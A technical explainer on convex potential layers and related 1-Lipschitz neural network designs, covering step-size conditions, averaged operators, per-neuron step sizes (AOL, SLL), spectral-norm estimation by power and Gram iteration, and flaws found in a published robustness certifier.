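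**When h is below 1/L**, the step x ↦ x − h∇f(x) is invertible. Different inputs have different outputs because the triangle inequality gives ‖u − hg‖ ≥ ‖u‖ − h‖g‖ ≥ (1 − hL)‖u‖. Every point z is also the output of some x, which can be found by iterating x ← z + h∇f(x). The iteration converges because each update multiplies distances by at most hL < 1. Song and Wang (2025), in *On Bauschke-Bendit-Moursi modulus of averagedness and classifications of averaged nonexpansive operators*, prove a general version that also covers maps not built from a gradient.

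**At 1/L.** Write P(x) = x − ∇f(x)/L for the step of this length. The expanded square becomes

‖P(x) − P(y)‖² + ‖(x − P(x)) − (y − P(y))‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖²,

which is the definition of a firmly nonexpansive map. Points can now merge, as 1 and 2 do in the table. Bauschke and Combettes show that P is the proximal operator of another convex function, so an explicit step of length 1/L on f is also an implicit step on a different potential. For the single neuron, P(x) = min(x, 0), the nearest point to x that is not positive.

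At step size 2/L, a convex potential layer computes x − (2/L)∇f(x) = 2P(x) − x, which reflects the input x through its proximal point P(x). *The Geometry of Monotone Operator Splitting Methods* (2023) states that a map M is firmly nonexpansive exactly when 2M(x) − x is 1-Lipschitz. The Baillon–Haddad theorem is therefore equivalent to the statement that the layer is 1-Lipschitz at step size 2/L.

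**Between 0 and 2/L.** Write N(x) = x − (2/L)∇f(x) for the full step. Every shorter step is a weighted mean of the identity and N:

x − h∇f(x) = (1 − α)x + αN(x), with α = hL/2.

A map of the form (1 − α)I + αN, with N 1-Lipschitz and α strictly between 0 and 1, is called α-averaged. Sherry and colleagues prove that the layer is α-averaged when h‖W‖² ≤ 2α. The full step need not be averaged, since f(x) = ½L‖x‖² gives N(x) = −x, which is not α-averaged for any α < 1.

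When h is above 2/L, the same formula holds with α > 1, so the weight on the identity is negative. *Conical averagedness and convergence analysis of fixed point algorithms* (2019) studies such maps. They can stretch distances by a factor of up to (α − 1) + α = hL − 1, which is 1.5 for the neuron with h = 2.5.

A more accurate discretization of the flow does not necessarily allow a larger step. Sherry and colleagues derive the same limit, h‖W‖² ≤ 2, for two standard higher-order methods, Heun's method and the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which compute the gradient two and four times per step. They also cite an explicit method for which the theory does not guarantee a 1-Lipschitz layer at any positive step size.

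### Averaged maps in a deep network

Let T₁ and T₂ be averaged, with constants α₁ and α₂ and 1-Lipschitz parts N₁ and N₂. Then

T₁(T₂(x)) = (1 − α₁)T₂(x) + α₁N₁(T₂(x))
= (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)x + (1 − α₁)α₂N₂(x) + α₁N₁(T₂(x)).

The maps N₂ and N₁∘T₂ are both 1-Lipschitz, so their weighted mean is too. The identity has the positive weight (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) in the composition, so the composition is averaged. *On α-Firmly Nonexpansive Operators in r-Uniformly Convex Spaces* (2021) extends this to any number of maps by induction, with the weights on the identity multiplied together.

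For twenty layers with α = ½, this product is about one in a million. Combettes and Yamada (2014) prove a much better constant in *Compositions and Convex Combinations of Averaged Nonexpansive Operators*. The ratio α/(1 − α) for the whole network need be no larger than the sum of the layers' ratios. Here each layer's ratio is 1, so the sum is 20, which gives α = 20/21 and a weight of about 0.048 on the identity.

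Averaged maps satisfy a stronger inequality than 1-Lipschitz maps do:

‖T(x) − T(y)‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖² − ((1 − α)/α) ‖(x − T(x)) − (y − T(y))‖².

With a = x − y and c = N(x) − N(y), it follows from the identity ‖(1 − α)a + αc‖² = (1 − α)‖a‖² + α‖c‖² − α(1 − α)‖a − c‖² and the bound ‖c‖ ≤ ‖a‖. For a gradient step, the result is the expanded square from the first proof.

If an averaged map T preserves every distance, the last term must be zero for every pair of points. Then x − T(x) is the same vector for all x, so T is a translation. A stack of layers whose steps are all strictly shorter than 2/L therefore cannot compute a rotation or a reflection of the whole space, at any depth.

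### Why denoisers use shorter steps and classifiers use the full one

Sherry and colleagues want averaged maps for plug-and-play, a method that recovers an image x from a damaged measurement y = Kx + noise, where K might be a blur. The method alternates a gradient step that reduces the misfit ‖Kx − y‖² with a pass through a trained denoiser until the image stops changing.

A 1-Lipschitz denoiser does not ensure that it settles. For example, repeating the map x ↦ −x flips the input back and forth forever. If T is averaged and has a fixed point z, then putting y = z in the inequality above gives

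‖T(x) − z‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − ((1 − α)/α) ‖x − T(x)‖².

Each application reduces the squared distance to z by at least an amount proportional to the squared length of the move. Since that distance cannot fall below zero, the lengths of the moves must tend to zero, and the sequence converges to a fixed point. A sufficiently short gradient step on the misfit is also averaged, so the composition rule applies to the whole loop.

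Sherry and colleagues trained a ten-layer denoiser on natural photographs with added noise of standard deviation 0.15, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. It performed about as well as DnCNN, a standard denoiser with no Lipschitz constraint, and had 369,280 trainable parameters to DnCNN's 670,531. When they applied each denoiser repeatedly to the same image, DnCNN diverged and theirs converged. Their method splits each step into substeps and rounds the number of substeps up, so h‖W‖² is almost always strictly below 2 and the network is averaged, though its α is not fixed in advance.

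Fixing α in advance forces each layer to take small steps. For a ten-layer network with α = ½, the rule from Sherry and colleagues requires α ≤ 1/11 in each layer, so each step is at most an eleventh of the full step. They also mention an alternative that keeps full steps, which is to take a weighted mean of the network's input and output.

A classifier applies each layer only once, so it needs large margins rather than convergence, and large margins are harder to reach if a layer shrinks distances between images of different classes. For example, suppose a single neuron in the plane has w = (−1, 1)/√2 and no bias. The full step sends (3, 5) to (5, 3), swapping the coordinates so that the larger comes first. Murari and colleagues use this to compute maxima exactly. Half that step sends (3, 5) to (4, 4), which loses the difference between the coordinates.

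Small shortfalls in step size compound with depth. At 95% of the full step, a layer multiplies a component it should reflect by −0.9 instead of −1, so after twenty such layers only about 12% of its length remains.

However, the full step can erase some directions. When all neurons are on, the layer multiplies a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖², which is zero when s² is half of ‖W‖². This is one reason to give each neuron its own step size.

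### Training with a fixed step

Meunier and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a constant h in place of 2/‖W‖². They measured accuracy on clean images and under a PGD attack with radius 36/255.

| Step h | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1 | 61.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.2 | 63.0 |
| 0.01 | 78.5 | 61.0 |

A larger step raised clean accuracy by up to 6.6 points, while accuracy under attack stayed within about 2 points and was highest at h = 0.1. With ReLU, the network can represent the same functions at each of these step sizes, because multiplying W and b by c and dividing h by c² leaves the layer unchanged. The differences in accuracy must therefore come from training. A small h probably acts as a soft limit, since the weights have to grow to produce the same layer.

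The gain in clean accuracy did not make the network more robust. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the network with h = 1 is robust on at most 61.5% of test images at this radius. The smallest network that Meunier and colleagues trained with the step 2/‖W‖² has 62.3% certified accuracy at the same radius and 75.6% clean accuracy. The comparison is rough because the networks may differ in size.

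The fixed-step networks have no certificate because their Lipschitz constants are unknown. A layer with fixed step h is guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz only if ‖W‖² ≤ 2/h, so its spectral norm must be at most about 1.4 for h = 1, 4.5 for h = 0.1 and 14 for h = 0.01. Training did not enforce these limits, and Meunier and colleagues do not report the trained weights' norms. One could measure the norms afterwards and bound each layer's Lipschitz constant by max(1, h‖W‖² − 1), but the product of these bounds over many layers might be too large for a useful certificate.

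## What is lost by using one step size for all neurons?

When every neuron of a ReLU layer is on, the layer multiplies the signal along each singular direction of W, a unit vector v with WWᵀv = s²v, by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖². The step size suits the top direction, where s = ‖W‖ and the factor is −1, so the layer flips the sign of the signal without shrinking it. The same step size applies to the other directions, although it isn't chosen for them. The table compares this with spectral normalization, which divides the matrix of an ordinary linear layer by its spectral norm.

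| s/‖W‖ | Factor in a CPL, all neurons on | Factor in a spectrally normalized layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | −0.62 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

Spectral normalization shrinks the weak directions most. If twenty layers in a row share a direction with s/‖W‖ = 0.1, normalized linear layers reduce the signal along it by a factor of 10²⁰, while convex potential layers keep about two thirds of it. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, point out that a layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on the direction it stretches most, and that these directions rarely line up from one layer to the next. With spectral normalization, signals and backpropagated gradients therefore shrink with depth.

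The skip connection largely avoids that problem, but using a single step size still has drawbacks. Directions with s between about 0.5 and 0.87 times ‖W‖ lose more than half their length, and a direction at about 0.71 times ‖W‖ is reduced to zero. Directions with small s pass through almost unchanged, so the neurons associated with them contribute little.

When ReLU neuron i is active, a step size of 2/‖wᵢ‖² would reflect x across the hyperplane wᵢᵀx + bᵢ = 0. The convex potential layer uses 2/‖W‖² for every neuron, so neuron i moves x only ‖wᵢ‖²/‖W‖² as far.

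If W = diag(3, 1), each of the two neurons reads one coordinate. The shared step size is 2/‖W‖² = 2/9, so the first neuron makes a full reflection and the second makes a ninth of one. When both neurons are on, the Jacobian is diag(−1, 7/9). The second neuron's smaller step is unnecessary, because the two neurons act on perpendicular directions and cannot add up to an overshoot. Its step stays small even when the first neuron is off, and the Jacobian is then diag(1, 7/9).

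Sometimes, though, a short step is necessary. If all k neurons in a layer share the same weight vector and bias, ‖W‖² is k times the squared length of that vector, so each neuron makes 1/k of a reflection and together they make exactly one. How far a neuron can move x while the layer stays 1-Lipschitz depends on how much its weight vector overlaps with the others.

### The condition WᵀW ⪯ T

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, turned this into a theorem. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries T₁, …, Tₖ, and suppose that WᵀW ⪯ T. The symbol ⪯ means that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, or equivalently that

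‖Wv‖² ≤ T₁v₁² + … + Tₖvₖ² for every vector v.

Then the layer

x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b)

is 1-Lipschitz for any non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz σ. Neuron i now has its own step size, 2/Tᵢ.

The proof is short. For two inputs x and y, let u = x − y, let p = Wᵀu be the difference between the neurons' inputs, and let r be the difference between their outputs. Since the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, pᵢrᵢ ≥ rᵢ² for each neuron. The layer turns u into u − 2WT⁻¹r, and

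‖u − 2WT⁻¹r‖² = ‖u‖² − 4 p·T⁻¹r + 4‖WT⁻¹r‖².

Let S be the sum of rᵢ²/Tᵢ over the neurons. The slope property gives p·T⁻¹r ≥ S. The condition on T, with v = T⁻¹r, gives ‖WT⁻¹r‖² ≤ S. So the right-hand side is at most ‖u‖² − 4S + 4S = ‖u‖².

With a separate Tᵢ for each neuron, the layer is still a gradient step, with step size 1, on the potential Σᵢ (2/Tᵢ)φ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ), where φ is the integral of σ. The condition on T makes this potential 2-smooth, so 1 is the largest step size that guarantees a 1-Lipschitz layer.

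T has to be diagonal because the slope property holds for each neuron separately. Suppose that two ReLU neurons without biases have weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. The full matrix T = WᵀW trivially satisfies WᵀW ⪯ T, but the resulting layer is not 1-Lipschitz, because it fixes the origin and moves the point (1, −1/√3) from a distance of about 1.15 from the origin to a distance of 2. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, note that the influential earlier method on which this type of proof rests mistakenly allowed non-diagonal matrices.

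The condition also limits separate step sizes. Setting every entry of v except the i-th to zero gives Tᵢ ≥ ‖wᵢ‖², so no neuron can go beyond a reflection. If all neurons make full reflections at once, then Tᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² for every i, and the diagonal matrix of the Tᵢ minus the matrix of inner products of the weight vectors has zeros on its diagonal. The condition also rules out negative eigenvalues, so this difference must be zero, which means the weight vectors are perpendicular.

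### Choosing T

The simplest choice is T = ‖W‖²I, which satisfies WᵀW ⪯ T by the definition of the spectral norm and gives back the convex potential layer. The same condition implies that the linear layer x ↦ WT^(−1/2)x + b is 1-Lipschitz. With T = ‖W‖²I, this linear layer uses spectral normalization, so Araujo and colleagues describe the convex potential layer as the residual version of spectral normalization.

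Prach and Lampert had already found a diagonal choice for linear layers, which they named Almost-Orthogonal Layers (AOL). It adds up the absolute values in each row of WᵀW:

Tᵢ = |wᵢ·w₁| + |wᵢ·w₂| + … + |wᵢ·wₖ|.

Their proof takes one line. In the expansion of ‖Wv‖², each term (wᵢ·wⱼ)vᵢvⱼ is at most ½|wᵢ·wⱼ|(vᵢ² + vⱼ²), and collecting these bounds gives T₁v₁² + … + Tₖvₖ². Putting this T into the theorem gives the residual form of AOL. (A neuron whose weight vector is zero would have Tᵢ = 0, but the layer can simply skip it.)

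For W = diag(3, 1), the matrix WᵀW is diag(9, 1) and its row sums are 9 and 1, so the two neurons get step sizes 2/9 and 2. Each neuron then makes a full reflection, and the Jacobian with both neurons on is diag(−1, −1). With a single step size of 2/9, it is diag(−1, 7/9).

The row sums also come from the Gershgorin circle theorem. For a square matrix A, each diagonal entry Aᵢᵢ is the center of a disc whose radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in row i. The theorem states that every eigenvalue of A lies in at least one of these discs. If z is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and zᵢ is its largest entry in absolute value, then row i of Az = λz gives (λ − Aᵢᵢ)zᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aᵢⱼzⱼ. Since |zⱼ| ≤ |zᵢ| for every j, dividing by zᵢ shows that |λ − Aᵢᵢ| is at most the radius.

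This applies to A = T − WᵀW, where T is the diagonal matrix of row sums. The diagonal entry Tᵢ − ‖wᵢ‖² equals the sum of |wᵢ·wⱼ| over the other neurons, which is the radius of its disc. Every disc touches zero without crossing it, so A has no negative eigenvalues.

Araujo and colleagues then made the bound adjustable. Multiplying a matrix by an invertible diagonal matrix on one side and by its inverse on the other changes the off-diagonal entries but not the eigenvalues. For any positive numbers q₁, …, qₖ, the same argument therefore allows

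Tᵢ = (|wᵢ·w₁|q₁ + … + |wᵢ·wₖ|qₖ)/qᵢ.

Training adjusts the qᵢ together with W and b. The resulting layer is called the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), after semidefinite programming, which is optimization under matrix conditions such as WᵀW ⪯ T. Setting every qᵢ to 1 gives the residual form of AOL.

### Where the row sums do worse

Absolute row sums ignore the signs of the inner products, so they can overestimate how much neurons reinforce each other. For example, suppose W has three unit weight vectors in the plane, at 0, 60 and −60 degrees. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the absolute values in each row sum to 2. But the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so ‖W‖² is only 1.5.

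When all three neurons are on, WWᵀ is 1.5 times the identity. The convex potential layer therefore has Jacobian −I, which preserves every distance, while setting T from the row sums gives the Jacobian −½I, which halves every distance. Neither choice of T is better for all weights.

Adjusting q does not fix the row sums here. Each Tᵢ equals 1 + (qⱼ + qₖ)/(2qᵢ), where qⱼ and qₖ are the other two entries of q, so Tᵢ is at least 2 for the neuron with the smallest q. Thus, although the condition WᵀW ⪯ T includes the convex potential layer as a special case, the SLL formula does not always produce that layer.

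The gap can be much wider in large layers. Suppose W is a large square matrix of independent random entries, scaled so that its columns have length about 1. Then ‖W‖² is close to 4, whatever the size. The typical inner product between two columns shrinks as the layer grows, but the number of inner products in each row sum grows faster, so a row sum is roughly 0.8√k. With k = 2,048 neurons, a row sum is about 37, so the row sums give steps about nine times shorter than the scalar choice.

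Prach and Lampert avoid starting from such a matrix by initializing their layers so that the row-sum bound is tight, for instance with orthogonal columns. They argue that training then favours nearly orthogonal columns because other weights shrink the output. In a trained convolution, they found that most off-diagonal entries of the corresponding matrix were close to zero. Araujo and colleagues partly explain this. If T − WᵀW must be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, then every Tᵢ must be at least its row sum. The row sums are therefore the smallest allowed choice, and they bring WT^(−1/2) as close to orthogonal as any such T can.

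Diagonal dominance is stricter than the theorem requires. In the three-neuron example, T = 1.5I satisfies the theorem's condition even though T − WᵀW is not diagonally dominant, since each row has 0.5 on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries that add up to 1. Searching over every valid diagonal T would be a convex optimization problem, but solving one for each layer at each training step is impractical.

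*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) offers a compromise that needs less computation, which is to take the row sums of a power of WᵀW and then the corresponding root. This is valid because, for symmetric matrices A and B without negative eigenvalues, A² ⪯ B² implies A ⪯ B. In the three-neuron example, the plain row sums give Tᵢ = 2. Squaring WᵀW first gives 1.73, the fourth power gives 1.61, and higher powers approach 1.5. For W = diag(3, 1), every power gives 9 and 1, so nothing is lost. In general, higher powers push all the Tᵢ towards ‖W‖², so the choice of power moves the layer between the AOL scaling and the scalar one. Using this method in SLL networks in place of the plain row sums raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to one percentage point.

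### Does the choice change what the layer can compute?

With ReLU, it changes less than the examples suggest, because rescaling the weights and biases can absorb separate step sizes just as it absorbs a single fixed one. Let V be the matrix with columns wᵢ/√Tᵢ and let c have entries bᵢ/√Tᵢ. Then

x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b) = x − 2Vσ(Vᵀx + c),

and the condition WᵀW ⪯ T becomes ‖V‖ ≤ 1. If ‖V‖ = 1, the right-hand side is exactly the convex potential layer with weights V. For W = diag(3, 1) and T = diag(9, 1), V is the identity matrix, and a convex potential layer with those weights also has the Jacobian diag(−1, −1).

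If ‖V‖ < 1, a convex potential layer with weights V would take too long a step. Adding one neuron fixes this. Its weight vector lies along the top singular direction of V and has squared length 1 − ‖V‖², which raises the spectral norm to 1. Its bias is so negative that the neuron never turns on for inputs in a given bounded set. On that set, a ReLU layer therefore loses no functions by using a scalar step size, as long as it can have this extra neuron.

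With ReLU, the trainable q's add no functions either. Multiplying the weight vector and bias of neuron i by qᵢ and then using plain row sums gives the same layer as the SLL formula with those q's. Araujo and colleagues expected the extra variables to make the layer more expressive, but their experiments used ReLU, where the variables only change the parametrization. With tanh, these rescalings change the function, so the choice of T can affect which functions a layer can represent.

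Using one step size can affect training in either case, because gradient descent on W behaves differently when a weak neuron has a full-sized step than when it first has to grow its weights to get one. On CIFAR-10, SLL networks certify more images than convex potential networks at the larger radii. But Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, trained classifiers on MNIST handwritten digits with ten limits on the network's Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100, and convex potential layers reached a lower training loss than SLL at every limit. The SLL loss was between about 1.2 and 8 times as high. Test accuracy differed little, ranging from 98.05% to 98.79% across all the methods they tested.

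Kuang and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. The two layer types had the same reconstruction error at all five compression levels. Both did about as well as principal component analysis, the best linear method, so their nonlinearity helped little on this task.

### Other layers with the same proof

The argument does not need the skip connection to be the identity. Consider a layer Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b) with any matrices H and G of the right sizes. For non-negative numbers λ₁, …, λₖ, the slope property makes the sum of λᵢrᵢ(pᵢ − rᵢ) non-negative. Araujo and colleagues prove that the layer is 1-Lipschitz if some choice of the λᵢ satisfies

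‖Hu + Gr‖² + 2[λ₁r₁(p₁ − r₁) + … + λₖrₖ(pₖ − rₖ)] ≤ ‖u‖²

for all vectors u and r, with p = Wᵀu. They write this as a condition on the eigenvalues of one large matrix. Setting H = 0 covers ordinary layers without a skip connection.

Setting H = I gives a full-strength skip connection. The ‖u‖² terms in the condition then cancel, and the remaining expression is linear in u, so it can be nonpositive for every u only if the linear part vanishes. This forces G = −WΛ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λᵢ. With Tᵢ = 2/λᵢ, the layer becomes x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), and the inequality reduces to WᵀW ⪯ T. So within this method of proof, a residual layer has to use the same weight vectors for input and output, and only the step sizes are free.

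Convex potential layers also restrict the choice of activation more than linear layers do. Brau and colleagues put them and SLL in a separate class because the guarantee covers the activation as part of the layer. GroupSort, an activation popular in other 1-Lipschitz networks, divides the neurons' values into groups and sorts each group. It is 1-Lipschitz, so it can follow any 1-Lipschitz linear layer. But it does not act on each neuron separately, and the inequality pᵢrᵢ ≥ rᵢ² fails. For example, if the input changes from (0, 0) to (1, −1), sorting in ascending order changes the output from (0, 0) to (−1, 1), so each output moves in the opposite direction to its input.

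If the activation σ is GroupSort, the residual layer can fail to be 1-Lipschitz. With W = T = I and no bias, the layer is x − 2σ(x). It sends (1, −1) to (3, −3) and leaves the origin fixed, which triples the distance between them.

The general theorem can give a loose Lipschitz bound even when it applies. MaxMin, which is GroupSort with groups of two, can be rewritten as a ReLU layer of the form Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx), since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and the minimum has a similar formula. Pauli and colleagues found that the smallest Lipschitz bound provable for MaxMin this way is √2, although its true constant is 1. They therefore derived separate inequalities for sorting, using the fact that sorting preserves the sum of each group.

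## How is the layer computed, and is the computed guarantee sound?

In a convex potential layer, multiplying by Wᵀ and W takes little compute and is exact up to rounding. The 1-Lipschitz guarantee depends on the norm ‖W‖, which is harder to compute.

### Convolutions in place of matrices

For images, Meunier and colleagues use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) over the image. A convolution is a linear map, so it can serve as Wᵀ. W is then the transposed convolution, which uses the same weights to spread each output value back over the pixels that produced it. The deep learning library PyTorch provides both operations. For a 32 × 32 image with 45 channels (values per pixel), a full matrix mapping the image to an output of the same size would have about 2.1 billion entries, while a 3 × 3 kernel has 18,225 weights.

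A convex potential layer has as many outputs as inputs, so the network needs other 1-Lipschitz operations to change the size of the signal. To add channels, Meunier and colleagues append channels filled with zeros, which changes no distances. Pooling shrinks the image by replacing each small window of pixels with its maximum or average, and both are 1-Lipschitz if the windows don't overlap. (Averaging 2 × 2 windows at least halves distances, so a network could double the result and keep the guarantee.) To get from thousands of features to one score per class, they truncate the output, keeping only some of its entries, which cannot increase the distance between two vectors.

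### Power iteration

Meunier and colleagues estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration. It starts from a unit vector u with d entries and repeats

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u = Wv / ‖Wv‖.

The estimate is ‖Wv‖. Each round multiplies u by WWᵀ and rescales it, so the component of u along a singular direction with singular value s is scaled in proportion to s². The component along the direction with the largest singular value gradually dominates, so ‖Wv‖ approaches ‖W‖.

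In training, they run one round of power iteration per step and store u for the next step. The weights change only a little between steps, so u stays close to the correct direction. This adds little computation because power iteration handles a single vector, while the layer processes a batch of 256 images. Before evaluation, they run 100 rounds for each layer. They do this only once because the weights no longer change.

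The paper justifies approximating the spectral norm of W by calling the exact computation NP-hard. That is true of some other matrix norms, but standard algorithms compute the spectral norm in polynomial time. The obstacle to computing it exactly is the size of W.

Convergence speed depends on r, the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. After t rounds, the size of the second component relative to the first has been multiplied by r^(2t). Over 100 rounds, it shrinks more than a billion times for r = 0.9, but only about 7.5 times for r = 0.99. Two nearly equal singular values cause little error on their own, since a mixture of their directions still gives nearly the right norm. The norm estimate converges slowly when many singular values lie slightly below the largest and the starting vector contains little of the top direction. If it contains none, the iteration never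 finds that direction in exact arithmetic.

Convolutions on large images tend to have singular values close to the largest one, because the response of a small kernel varies smoothly with spatial frequency. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with nine weights of 1 has a largest singular value of 9 on an image whose borders wrap around. The next largest is 8.88 on a 32 × 32 image and 8.998 on a 224 × 224 image.

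### Power iteration makes the step too long

Since v has length 1, ‖Wv‖ is never larger than ‖W‖. Power iteration therefore approaches the norm from below, so a step computed from its estimate is at least as long as the largest safe step, and usually slightly longer.

Suppose the estimate is (1 − δ)‖W‖. By the earlier eigenvalue argument, the layer's Lipschitz constant can then reach

2/(1 − δ)² − 1 ≈ 1 + 4δ.

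For δ = 0.001, the bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant is about 1.004. The largest network that Meunier and colleagues trained has 135 layers, so the bound for the whole network is 1.004^135, or about 1.7. If the computed radius is 36/255 ≈ 0.141, the guaranteed radius would then be only about 0.082.

This is a theoretical worst case. To reach it, two inputs would have to differ along the most stretched direction of every layer, with the right neurons switched on each time. But a δ of 0.001 is plausible. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) ran power iteration on 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. After 100 rounds, the estimates were on average 0.14% too low.

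Power iteration may be more accurate on trained layers than on random matrices because it starts from a stored vector that is already close to the correct one. Meunier and colleagues state that 100 rounds are enough, but report no measured error. Their certified accuracies therefore hold only if power iteration has converged.

If the estimates are slightly low, the true radii are slightly smaller than the reported ones.

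### Upper bounds by Gram iteration

Any number S that is at least ‖W‖ gives a safe step size of 2/S². But a loose S makes the step smaller than it could be, and these shortfalls compound with depth, so Meunier and colleagues avoided the available upper bounds. If S is 50% too large, a single layer keeps only 11% of the length of a component it should reflect.

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, gives upper bounds that are tight enough. It starts from M = W and repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After N rounds, it takes the Frobenius norm of M (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and then the 2^N-th root. In terms of the singular values s₁, s₂, … of W, the result is

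(s₁^p + s₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(N+1).

The sum includes the largest singular value, so the result is never below ‖W‖. As p grows, the largest term dominates and the result approaches ‖W‖. For W = diag(3, 1), the bound is 3.162 before the first round, 3.009 after one round and 3.00006 after two. The entries of M would soon overflow, so the program divides M by its Frobenius norm in each round and multiplies the accumulated factors back in at the end. Without that last step, the result would not be an upper bound.

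The table shows the average relative errors and running times on the random matrices.

| Method | Rounds | Relative error | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | −3.3% | 1.1 |
| Power iteration | 100 | −0.14% | 10 |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −0.0002% | 104 |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +0.0007% | 1.8 |
| Gram iteration | 12 | below +0.000000001% | 2.1 |
| Singular value decomposition | – | reference | 1,470 |

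With an overestimate of 0.0007% per layer, 135 layers would keep 99.6% of a component that each of them should reflect.

Gram iteration converges most slowly when all singular values are equal, as in an orthogonal matrix, where power iteration is exact immediately. With 2,048 equal singular values, the bound is 0.37% too high after ten rounds, and each further round halves the error. Gram iteration also needs the matrix itself, while power iteration needs only matrix-vector products.

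These bounds can also repair the certificate of an already trained network. Let e be the estimate of the weight matrix's spectral norm used in a layer's step size, and let S be an upper bound on the true norm. The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of 1 and 2S²/e² − 1. Dividing the certified radii by the product of these Lipschitz bounds over all layers makes the radii sound again, apart from rounding error. If S exceeds e by 0.01% in each of 135 layers, the radii shrink by about 5%.

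SLL layers avoid the problem differently. Their step sizes come from a direct formula, so there is no iteration to stop too early.

### What happens at the image border

A kernel at the edge of an image needs values for pixels outside the image. Circular padding takes them from the opposite edge, and zero padding sets them to zero. (Zero padding is unrelated to appending channels of zeros.) Most image networks use zero padding, but circular padding makes the norm easier to compute because the Fourier transform then splits the convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency. The norm of the convolution is the largest of these matrices' norms. With 45 channels on a 32 × 32 image, there are 1,024 matrices of size 45 × 45.

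Delattre and colleagues applied Gram iteration to all these small matrices at once. On the convolutions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, this took 1 to 3 milliseconds per layer, while an exact method took 3 to 18 seconds. The two methods gave the same values to within 0.01.

A bound for circular padding may not hold for zero padding. For example, on a row of three pixels, a filter that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour has norm √3 ≈ 1.73 with circular padding and 1.80 with zero padding. The circular norm is smaller because the filter responds most strongly to values that alternate in sign, and values cannot alternate all the way around a ring of three pixels.

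The same thing happens in real networks. For one layer of ResNet18, the circular bound was 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding gave 4.41. Power iteration never overestimates the norm, so the true norm was at least 4.41 up to rounding, and the circular bound was about half a percent too low.

Yi proved in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) that the norm with zero padding is at most the largest response over all frequencies, including those that do not fit the image. For the three-pixel filter, this gives a bound of 2. In 2024, Delattre and colleagues used this result to derive a factor that turns the bound for circular padding into a valid one for zero padding. But for small kernels on 32 × 32 images, the factor adds a few percent to the bound, which adds up over many layers.

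They also gave a method that works directly on the kernel. It convolves the kernel with itself in each round, which corresponds to replacing M with MᵀM, and then adds up absolute values and takes a root. The result is valid for images of any size. This method was the most accurate in their tests on random 3 × 3 kernels with up to 32 channels, where power iteration was still below the true norm after 100 rounds. Its drawback is memory use, because the kernel's width almost doubles in every round, from 3 to 129 after six.

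*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives a bound that holds for both kinds of padding and takes the same amount of computation for any image size. It treats the kernel as a four-dimensional array and generalizes the spectral norm to such arrays. The layer's true norm lies between the kernel's generalized norm and √(hw) times that norm, where h and w are the kernel's height and width. The upper bound is therefore at most three times the true norm for a 3 × 3 kernel, and exact for a 1 × 1 kernel.

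The upper bound is proven, but it is computed with a generalized power iteration, which approaches the array's norm from below and can settle on a value that is too small. The computed number may therefore not be an upper bound. Grishina and colleagues recommend restarting the iteration several times. An older bound based on power iteration also came out too small on a 1 × 1 layer of ResNet18, where Delattre and colleagues computed a value of 2.03 for a norm of 2.05.

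### A verified certifier and the flaws it exposed

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that such errors can be exploited in the published certifier for GloRo. GloRo, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, trains ordinary networks to have small Lipschitz bounds and then certifies their predictions.

To avoid dividing by zero, the certifier's power iteration added 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before dividing by it. For layers with very small weights, this made the estimated norm far too low. Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The certifier then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples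 within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the certifier had declared all 8,682 robust.

Another bug made the certifier accept any input whose logits were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. In a third failure, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant 0 for extremely small weights, so the certifier accepted every prediction.

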